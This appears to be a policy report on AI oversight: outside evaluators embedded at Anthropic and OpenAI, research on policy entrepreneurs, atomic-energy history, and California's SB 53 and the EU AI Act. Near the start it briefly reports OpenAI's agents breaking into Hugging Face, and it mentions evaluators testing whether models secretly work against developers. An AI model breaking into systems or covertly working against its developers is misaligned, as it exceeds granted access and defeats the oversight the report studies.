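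Other insiders had spoken out in 2026 before Amodei did. Employees issued a letter in July, and researchers left Anthropic and warned that AI might threaten human existence. Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which made such warnings harder to dismiss. Amodei had an advantage over the employees because he could make commitments on behalf of a company.

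Outside evaluation also predated Amodei's essay. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, takes no payment for this work. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists partnerships with developers going back to March 2023. METR's most detailed study of Anthropic began on 12 August, a month before the essay, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Amodei turned the existing practice into a public promise that others could hold the companies to.

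### Whether the companies kept their promises

By December 2026 Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had kept only part of Altman's. Both companies had at first sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced METR's terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

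OpenAI announced shorter, task-specific agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Risk reports, and how far AI is speeding up the company's research | Findings without approval; Anthropic can require redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
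| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports, with redactions; anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Findings, once OpenAI has removed confidential information |
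| **Transluce at OpenAI** | OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | Findings, on the same condition |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR published its first results from Anthropic on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. This is some evidence of METR's independence, since a company would be unlikely to advertise that finding.

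METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the material METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take METR's conclusions on trust more than METR thinks ideal.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards yet for this work, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

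The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the stronger promise of 12 September. The accord may therefore have given OpenAI a lower standard to meet, but it also gave companies with no earlier promise a reason to bring in evaluators.

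In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, the evaluators may miss a good deal, because employees often know which questions to ask. Critics of emergency cooling systems in nuclear reactors, for example, got much of their best evidence from the Atomic Energy Commission's own staff.

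Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and either company could end these arrangements because no law requires them. So far, the public has learned more about Anthropic from outside evaluation than it otherwise would have, but neither company has given an evaluator the power to stop anything it does.

Amodei's main request, for slower progress, has had less effect outside his own company. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It had also barred each new frontier model for 14 days from helping to develop its successors, except in safety work. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company moved more than 100 employees from improving models to alignment and security.

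Google, by contrast, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Paul Berg and his colleagues had more success with their 1974 pause on gene splicing. Other laboratories observed it, but they did not have investors expecting a new product every few months.

### The charge that insiders write rules for their employers

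In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on "fear-mongering". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, made a similar argument against Amodei's second essay, saying that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shape the rules and keep newcomers out. Karpf (2026) was more sympathetic to regulation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* but asked why anyone should let the industry police itself. He pointed out that when Amodei proposed slowing the commercial race down, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

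A company in the lead can gain from a rule that slows everyone equally, because its competitors have less chance to catch up. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposals serve his company, but they only partly fit that suspicion. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, including Anthropic's. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has imposed on itself. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei opposes broad preemption of state laws, a position that would leave states free to be stricter.

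Amodei also faces critics who think he asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to the second essay by promoting a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei, whose company has a commercial interest in continuing to build AI, answers that a ban or a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

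Cédric O and Amodei both had a financial stake in an AI company, but O opposed binding rules on models and Amodei asked for them. A stake in the industry is a good reason to examine an insider's proposals closely, but it is not enough to predict whether the insider will support or oppose regulation.

Le Pogam's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Amodei wrote pages about keeping AI under control and nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Amodei's plan would let an agency extend the waiting period and block a model's release. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the heads of such an agency at will. The man now coordinating American AI policy has already rejected a pause.

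## What systematic studies and failed campaigns show about individual influence

Frances Kelsey became known because a drug stayed off the market, Daniel Ford because an agency held a hearing, and Scott Wiener because a bill became law. Drug reviewers who had doubts but gave way, and campaigners whom officials ignored, left little for historians to find. A collection of famous cases therefore tends to make individuals look more influential than they are, even if every account is accurate.

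Suppose a hundred towns each have an energetic campaigner against gas drilling, another hundred have none, and ten towns in each group ban drilling. The campaigners made no difference. But a researcher who starts from the twenty bans and looks for the person behind each one would find ten campaigners and could write a convincing account of how each one won, without ever coming across the ninety who failed.

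### How researchers find policy entrepreneurs

In much of the academic work on policy entrepreneurs, researchers pick a policy that changed, ask insiders who mattered most, and check whether that person behaved as entrepreneurs are supposed to. *Wind(ow) of Change* (Frisch-Aviram, Cohen and Beeri, 2020) reviewed 229 articles published between 1984 and 2017 and classified the strategies they described. More than two-thirds of the studies concerned national or international policy, where the best-known people work. The classification describes what entrepreneurs do, but it cannot show which strategies work.

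A few researchers have looked at places where nothing changed, with mixed results. Mintrom found that American states were less likely to adopt school choice when nobody championed it. In Colorado, Deserai Crow found policy entrepreneurs in the communities that pursued a new kind of water right and none in those that did not. But campaigns to change the degree requirements for nurses failed in three states that had an entrepreneur and succeeded in a fourth that had none. Several entrepreneurs tried and failed to win a national drought policy in the United States, while Australia adopted one without an entrepreneur. Even the comparisons that suggest entrepreneurs matter are hard to interpret, because sensible campaigners choose places where they are likely to succeed.

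Local disputes over fracking, a method of extracting gas and oil by fracturing rock, offer more cases. *Understanding Local Fracking Regulation* describes how hundreds of municipalities in New York State passed policies against fracking between 2008 and 2012. Two lawyers, Helen and David Slottje, visited more than 80 of them to explain how to use their land-use powers. Gwen Arnold surveyed municipal clerks about the advocates in their towns. In *Does Entrepreneurship Work?*, Arnold (2021) points out that entrepreneurs often get credit for major changes, although few researchers had tested their influence across many places.

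Arnold sorted the New York advocates into highly engaged activists, less active advocates and concerned citizens, and doubted whether the last group counted as entrepreneurs. Local newspaper archives, which recorded who worked with whom, suggest that opponents of fracking did better when they had more connections and brought in newcomers, while supporters did better when they had ties to key decision-makers. Both sides were more successful when they had more allies, which fits Mintrom's emphasis on teams. However, people also join a campaign because it looks likely to win.

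Researchers searched Pennsylvania for campaigners whom insiders might not have mentioned. Their assistants spent nearly two years collecting names from 3,746 local newspaper articles and finding email addresses online. They contacted 996 people, and 121 replied. Of these, 37 met the researchers' definition of a policy entrepreneur, which covered the time, money or reputation a person had invested, their aims and methods, and whether they worked with anyone else.

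On average, these 37 campaigners rated their success at getting officials to adopt policies between "not too successful" and "somewhat successful". Expertise and good connections had no clear relationship to success, but those who built networks, had good people skills or drew on varied sources reported more success at getting officials' attention. With so few people and so many comparisons, some of these links could easily be due to chance, and the campaigners' ratings of their own success may not be accurate.

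### Emails and briefings for legislators

In a randomised experiment, advocates can't choose friendly targets, because the researcher decides by lot who hears from them. In late 2021, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) compared offices that received a story about AI, offices that received expert information, and a control group that received only a description of the organisation. The messages stressed either technological competition or ethics, making six versions. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives the example of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

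Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on a link to more material, registered for a webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control group and stories by 34 percent, too small a difference to show that stories worked better. Ethical and economic messages did equally well. An advocate without technical credentials can apparently compete for a legislator's initial attention, even on a technical subject.

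Those percentages are relative to the control group. If 50 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain email, a 34 percent increase would make that 67. A click shows that someone in the office, perhaps an aide, was curious. Even attending a webinar does not show that a legislator changed her mind, drafted a bill or voted differently. The experiment also did not compare one advocate with another, so it is better evidence about types of message than about the people who send them.

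Advocates can also get legislators' attention without winning their support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, tested stories about public investment in childcare on state legislators and found that the stories could reduce support for it. Studies of two programmes that bring research to legislators reported better results. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, found that outreach changed some of the language state legislators used in public. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that matching researchers with congressional offices affected the use of research evidence in legislation. But sponsors can easily add research to a bill to support something they had already decided to do.

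*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) tested whether private briefings led legislators to back bills publicly. Adam Zelizer worked with a staff member of the veterans' caucus in a state legislature that he does not name. The staffer offered 76 legislators a private briefing on four of sixteen bills, chosen at random for each legislator, so the other twelve bills served as a comparison. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills in their briefings and 8.1 percent of the rest. The effect was similar for bills that reached the floor, where everyone would have heard of them, so the briefings probably did more than remind legislators that a bill existed.

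One of the bills contained a serious drafting error, which its sponsor corrected after the briefings but before the vote. About 76 percent of the legislators the staffer was assigned to brief on that bill voted for it, compared with 93 percent of the others. This evidence is limited because Zelizer singled out the bill afterwards, but it suggests that information can also make legislators more cautious.

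The setting was unusually favourable to a lone staffer. The legislature had little staff of its own, and none of the 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. Only one of the sixteen bills received any "no" votes. A briefing on drug approval or AI would compete with lobbying by companies that have much more to lose than the opponents of a scholarship for student soldiers.

A second experiment in the same legislature added a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned there and knew many of the members. He and the caucus's staffer gave the same information in person to different, randomly chosen legislators. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) found that the staffer's briefings raised support by about 4 percentage points after adjusting for differences between the bills, while the advocate's had no detectable effect.

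Camp and colleagues also ran three experiments in a northern state, where representatives of colleges and universities sent policy information to legislators and asked them to tweet their support. None had a detectable effect, and in the last one no legislator tweeted about the programme.

Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than an outside advocate. This is plausible, and would mean the messenger's position mattered more than his passion or personal history. But the experiment had only one staffer and one advocate, so the staffer may simply have been better at explaining bills. All four experiments also took place after the bills' content was largely settled. Several people in the earlier cases did their most effective work before that point, including Estes Kefauver, who had his efficacy requirement ready before the thalidomide story broke.

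### Leaders who died in office and officials who changed the result

Researchers can more easily test whether the person in a post matters when something unrelated to the work removes that person. *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, compares economic growth before and after the deaths of 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between the end of the Second World War and 2000. A recession can help remove a leader at an election, but it rarely causes a death of this kind, so the economy is unlikely to explain the changes of leader in the study.

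After these deaths, growth rose or fell by more than its usual variation would explain. This comes close to Greenstein's second test, with the successor as the substitute. Jones and Olken found the effect mainly in autocracies and found no clear effect in democracies. Legislatures, parties and courts may limit how far a new leader can depart from the old one's policies.

National growth is a very crude measure of influence over regulation. A president could dismiss a nuclear commissioner, or a governor could veto an AI bill, without visibly affecting the national economy. The study supports the general idea that individuals have more influence when they face fewer constraints, but it does not show that leaders in democracies are unimportant to safety rules.

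Michael Best, Jonas Hjort and David Szakonyi studied much less powerful people in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (2023). They compared the prices paid for very similar goods across 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies. Many procurement officers buy for more than one organisation, and many organisations use more than one officer, which helps to separate the two influences. If one officer pays more than another for the same pens at both a hospital and a school, the difference is probably due to the officer, but if both officers pay more at the hospital, it is probably due to the hospital.

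Best and colleagues found that officers and organisations together accounted for 39 percent of the variation in prices. They also found that a rule favouring domestic suppliers in bidding improved results substantially, but only when ineffective buyers applied it. Replacing the people who apply a rule can therefore change what it achieves.

Examiners of American disability benefit claims have a job closer to Kelsey's, since they read a file and approve or refuse it. Their offices assign applications more or less at random among examiners who handle the same kinds of case, so strict and lenient examiners should see similar applicants. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013), Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand estimated that the outcome could depend on the examiner for 23 percent of applicants, and that the rest would have had the same outcome with any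 examiner.

If FDA reviewers in 1960 differed in a similar way, most drug applications would have had the same outcome whoever reviewed them, but for a minority, perhaps including thalidomide's, the outcome would have depended on the reviewer. This makes Kelsey's importance more believable than her story alone does. The comparison doesn't show how large that minority was at the FDA, where three specialists reviewed the thalidomide application and superiors could intervene. The share might be even smaller for reactors, because an agency licenses only a few and many people examine each one.

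The experiments with legislators support a more modest view of outside advocates' influence. A briefing that made each member of a 40-seat chamber 5 percentage points more likely to back a bill would add two votes on average. Two votes would have changed the Cambridge council's 5–4 decision to pause some gene-splicing research, but not the Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws. An average is also a poor measure of the influence of a senator who controls a committee or decides to abandon a deal. California's governor was able to veto SB 1047, an AI bill, after large majorities had passed it.

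None of these studies can show whether a strict regulator is a good one. A buyer who pays less for the same pens has done better, but a reviewer who refuses a drug may have prevented a disaster or withheld a useful treatment. Severe accidents are too rare for researchers to compare officials by the number they prevent. No one has randomly assigned people to run a nuclear regulator either, so the best available evidence about such decisions is still careful histories, including those of people who failed.

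### Szilard and Bohr reach the top

Few outsiders have had better access to power than Leo Szilard and Niels Bohr. Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and helped write the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that alerted President Franklin Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. Bohr, a Danish Nobel laureate, escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became a consultant to the Manhattan Project, the secret American-led programme to build the bomb.

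Bohr feared an arms race after the war. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the project before they used the bomb. He hoped that early openness would make international control possible. Felix Frankfurter, a US Supreme Court justice, took the idea to Roosevelt, and Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for Britain's atomic work, was sympathetic.

Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, met Bohr in May 1944, but the meeting went badly and Churchill rejected any approach to the Soviets. Roosevelt was much friendlier that August. He told Bohr that he agreed about approaching the Soviet Union and was optimistic that Churchill would come to agree too. The following month, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and signed a secret agreement to keep the project hidden and continue their atomic partnership after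 the war. It also called for inquiries into Bohr's activities, to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

Szilard tried to reach Roosevelt again in the spring of 1945, when Germany was close to defeat. Einstein wrote him another letter of introduction, and Eleanor Roosevelt agreed to see him in May, but the president died on 12 April. Harry Truman's White House sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, and they met in South Carolina on 28 May. Szilard argued that using the bomb might start an arms race with the Soviet Union. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought that having the bomb would make the Soviets easier to manage in Eastern Europe, and worried about how to justify the project's enormous cost to Congress.

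Szilard then went to Washington to see J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of the Los Alamos laboratory, who disagreed with him. Oppenheimer sat on a panel of four scientists advising the Interim Committee, which made recommendations on the bomb. On 1 June the committee advised using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Scientists in Chicago, including Szilard, proposed a demonstration first, but Oppenheimer's panel reported on 16 June that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

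Szilard then organised a petition to Truman, which about 70 of his Chicago colleagues signed in July. It went through army channels to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, who held it until 1 August. Truman probably never saw it, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

Many scientists shared Szilard's reservations about using the bomb. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that July, only 15 percent favoured using it in whatever way was most effective militarily. The most popular choice, with 46 percent, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. But the leaders deciding how to use the bomb didn't need the scientists' agreement, and secrecy prevented the scientists from taking their argument to newspapers or Congress. Leaders valued the physicists' advice on whether a bomb would work much more than their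 views on diplomacy.

A more persuasive advocate might not have done better. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, urged Truman to approach the Soviet Union directly about controlling atomic weapons. Stimson had the rank that Bohr lacked, but his proposal did not become policy either. When the United States presented a plan for international control to the United Nations in 1946, the Soviet Union opposed it. Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the American project, so an earlier disclosure might have created less goodwill than Bohr hoped. A demonstration of the bomb was more feasible, since the Americans could have arranged one without Soviet consent, but their senior scientific advisers opposed it.

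The actions of many of the same scientists over the following year suggest that people who don't hold power can also reliably influence decisions about a dangerous technology.

### The defeat of the May-Johnson bill

In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill to create a permanent atomic energy commission. Lawyers for the War Department had drafted most of the bill. The commission's members would work part-time, active-duty officers could hold its top posts, and scientists who broke its secrecy rules could go to prison. May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, planned to finish the hearings in one day.

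Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos objected to the secrecy, the penalties and the prospect of continued military control. Their complaints helped force a second day of hearings, at which Szilard testified. They talked to reporters, visited members of Congress and, in November, formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. But Oppenheimer and two other prominent physicists, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, had at first endorsed the bill.

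The scientists also found allies who had their own reasons to oppose the May-Johnson bill. Truman's budget director, Harold Smith, thought it gave the president too little control over the commission. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, wanted to lead on atomic energy and became chairman of a new Senate committee on the subject. The physicist Edward Condon advised the committee, and James Newman, a lawyer in the executive branch, helped draft an alternative bill, which McMahon introduced that December. It provided for five full-time civilian commissioners, and Truman backed it over May-Johnson.

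Szilard took part in both campaigns and was as stubborn and well informed in May 1945 as he was that October, so his personal qualities cannot explain why the first failed and the second succeeded. By October the bomb was public knowledge, so he could argue about it openly. He no longer had to change the mind of a president or his closest advisers, because he was now opposing a bill, which has to pass several committees and votes and can be stopped at any one of them. He also had an organisation behind him and a senator who wanted the scientists' help.

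Civilian control was the easier aim, however, because it required no concession from the Soviet Union and did not ask the government to give up a weapon in wartime. Szilard was also not indispensable to the second campaign. Hundreds of scientists took part, and Smith and Newman might have weakened May-Johnson without him, though probably not as quickly or with as much public support.

The victory was also incomplete. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946 and strengthened the case for secrecy and a military role. The Senate added a committee that let the armed forces follow the commission's work and appeal its decisions. McMahon's bill, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created the AEC under civilian control but kept strict secrecy rules.

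## What the record implies for the design of AI oversight

In 1945 and 1946 Leo Szilard and his allies fought over who would run the new atomic energy commission. Anyone drafting a law on AI has to decide how much should depend on who gets such a job. Frances Kelsey's careful review kept thalidomide off the US market, but the law she worked under was rather alarming, since a less careful reviewer could have let the drug through by doing nothing.

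Safety depends on who holds a post when a rule gives that official a lot of discretion and nobody else can correct a mistake in time. This is true of parts of California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

### What happens when the regulator is silent

SB 53 gives officials no equivalent of the sixty days Kelsey had to object before a drug went on sale. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. No official has to read the report first, and none can refuse the release. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

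The EU also lets companies release general-purpose models without prior approval, but its regulator can act afterwards. The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The amended Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the Commission to demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then tell the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

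A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million (3 percent) for refusing, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But under the Act, the Commission only "may" take each of these steps, so a timid head of the AI Office could probably leave a dangerous model on sale without breaking the law.

Another part of the AI Act requires companies to get a national regulator's approval before testing high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, on real people. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* shows that under the Act as adopted in 2024, thirty days without an answer counts as approval, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The risk is limited because participants must normally consent and the company must explain why it needs more time if it wants to test for longer than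 six months.

Under another part of the Act, a national authority's restriction on an unsafe system counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another national authority objects within three months. An official can therefore act alone, without first persuading 26 other countries.

A sensible default risks the mistake that is easier to correct. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off, so releasing it first and checking later may be tolerable. If anyone can download the model, nobody can undo the release, and the case for requiring approval beforehand is much stronger. The drawback of requiring approval is that an understaffed office could hold up a harmless model indefinitely without giving a reason.

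### Separating promotion from oversight

Critics of the AEC objected that it promoted the reactors it was supposed to regulate. SB 53 avoids that problem fairly well. A consortium within the Government Operations Agency is to plan the CalCompute cluster, while the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and only the attorney general can seek penalties.

The EU's arrangement is closer to the AEC's, because the Commission has sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and also wants Europe to use more AI. Its AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and the Commission says his work covers "innovation and adoption" as well as testing models. The person who advises on whether a model is dangerous should probably not also have to think about how to get it adopted. This overlap doesn't show that promotion has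 weakened any decision, though, and the Office has had its powers for only a few months.

Jack Devanney complains that the NRC has no reason to consider the downsides of delay because safety is its only job. An AI regulator with the same mandate would have the same problem. Legislators can address this by telling the agency to weigh a product's benefits in each decision, without making the industry's growth one of its goals.

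### Protecting people who report a danger

Morris Rosen, who had objected in writing to the AEC's emergency cooling criteria, lost his post as the public hearing began. SB 53 protects some employees of AI companies from that kind of treatment. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing these employees for reporting a violation of the law's disclosure rules or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

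Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Directors and senior officers see the reports every quarter, except those that accuse them.

The burden of proof favours the employee. Suppose a tester is dismissed soon after reporting a danger. She need only show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. In the meantime, she can ask a court for temporary relief, and the court must consider whether the dismissal would discourage her colleagues from speaking up.

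Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) welcomed the secure channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a problem while doing other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), notes that legislators also removed contractors from its coverage. The law does not include outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell, so it would probably do little for the two former OpenAI employees who believed they were dismissed over their contact with evaluators.

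California also exempts these reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymous, aggregated information about them each year. There are good reasons to keep them secret, since a report might reveal its author or how to attack a model. But the exemption means a lawyer could not demand these reports as Myron Cherry demanded the AEC's memos.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a federal bill in May 2025 to protect whistleblowers among current and former employees of AI companies. His office said in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage these employees from approaching the government. Twenty-two groups have backed the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But Legisletter's *S.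 1792* shows that in June 2026 the bill was still in the Senate health and labour committee, where only one of the 23 members had cosponsored it.

In the EU, people who reported breaches of the AI Act had no automatic protection from retaliation until 2 August 2026, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. General EU whistleblower law now protects them. The AI Office's secure reporting tool is open to people "working with" a developer, which seems to include contractors.

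The EU has also given its own advisers a way to raise concerns. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk. The Office may then investigate, but doesn't have to. The AI Board, which represents the member governments, gives its opinion on these alerts, so the panel has a way to reach people outside the Commission that Rosen lacked at the AEC.

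### Removal protection and other checks

*Trump v. Slaughter* has probably ruled out removal protection for the heads of a federal AI regulator. That protection would not have ensured strict oversight on its own, because it keeps a lenient official in office as securely as a strict one.

California voters elect their attorney general, so the governor cannot dismiss the official who enforces SB 53. But only the attorney general can seek penalties from a company that publishes a misleading report, so enforcement depends heavily on who wins the election.

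Osborne Clarke shows that the EU's AI Act protects the independence of some oversight bodies more than others. National authorities must act independently and impartially, and members of the scientific panel may neither seek nor take instructions. The AI Office has a weaker guarantee because the Act gives the office's powers to the Commission, which can reorganise its own departments.

Legislators can also add checks that don't depend on officials. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes one based on nuclear power. Developers would have to carry insurance and would be liable for catastrophic harm from AI, up to a cap, even if nobody proved them at fault. Insurers would then have a financial reason to inspect developers. American nuclear insurers already send specialised engineers to inspect reactors. The nuclear industry also has its own inspection body. When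 two top executives at one utility ignored warnings, the body shared those warnings with the company's board and the NRC, which led to the executives' dismissal.

Insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to base prices on, and a cap leaves the largest losses with the victims or the government. Trout accepts that insurance cannot fully replace regulation. The story of the two executives also depends partly on the NRC, because a warning to a regulator is less of a threat if the regulator is unlikely to act on it.

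### Staff who can judge a model

A regulator without technical staff has to take a company's word for what its model can do. The AI Act requires each national authority to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, and governments must report every two years on whether the authority's resources are adequate. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf. In August 2026, the Commission acknowledged that enforcement would depend on governments giving their authorities enough resources.

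SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but doesn't require it to hire anyone who could assess them. An earlier version would have required independent audits of developers from 2030, but legislators dropped it to satisfy opponents. California will therefore rely heavily on what developers report about themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has staff who can test a model but no power to stop its release.

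Expertise is also harder to restore than a rule, since the NRC needs more than eighteen months to train a recruit fully.

### How many reviewers should be able to stop a release

Adding reviewers makes a decision depend less on any one of them, but how much this improves safety depends on the voting rule. In a hypothetical example, reviewers judge each model independently before release. Each reviewer, acting alone, would stop 30 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones.

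Now suppose there are three reviewers and any of them can stop a release. A dangerous model gets through only if all three miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3 percent. The reviewers therefore stop 65.7 percent of dangerous models, but also 14.3 percent of safe ones. If two of the three must agree to stop a release, they stop only 21.6 percent of dangerous models and 0.7 percent of safe ones. One reviewer working alone would stop more dangerous models than this, because each reviewer misses the danger more often than not.

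The last two columns of the table show what happens if one reviewer always says yes or always says no.

| Who can stop a release | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models stopped if one reviewer never objects | Safe models stopped if one reviewer always objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A single reviewer** | 30% | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| **Any of three** | 65.7% | 14.3% | 51% | 100% |
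| **Two of three together** | 21.6% | 0.7% | 9% | 9.8% |

Giving each reviewer a veto protects the public fairly well from a careless reviewer, but lets one stubborn reviewer block everything. Requiring two reviewers to agree before blocking anything protects companies from the stubborn reviewer, but lets most of the danger through.

The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each mistake does. If 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, replacing one reviewer with three who can each veto a release would stop about 3.6 more dangerous models and 8.3 more safe ones. The change is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does at least 2.3 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, the ratio of harms is surely much higher.

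These figures hold only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all read the same company's test report. If the three always agreed, they would amount to one reviewer, and both voting rules would stop 30 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones. If they made one shared judgement half the time and judged independently the rest of the time, individual vetoes would stop about 48 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. A two-vote rule would stop about 26 percent and 3 percent.

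A second or third reviewer is more useful if they look at different evidence. The three thalidomide reviewers, each from a different speciality, did this to some extent. Several AI evaluators would be more useful if they chose their own tests instead of checking the developer's.

Better reviewers would improve the results more than a different voting rule. If each reviewer spotted a dangerous model with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, and was no more likely to object to a safe one, requiring two votes to block a model would stop 64.8 percent of dangerous models and still only 0.7 percent of safe ones. That is almost as many dangerous models as the vetoes stopped.

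### Where the nuclear and drug comparisons fail

Many of these lessons come from reactors and medicines, and AI differs from both. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Hatz argues that the comparison can supply useful concepts and warnings about approaches that failed, and can make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, although critics often object that the technologies are too different. Her argument is reasonable, but she left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so her review was likely to favour authors who found the comparison useful.

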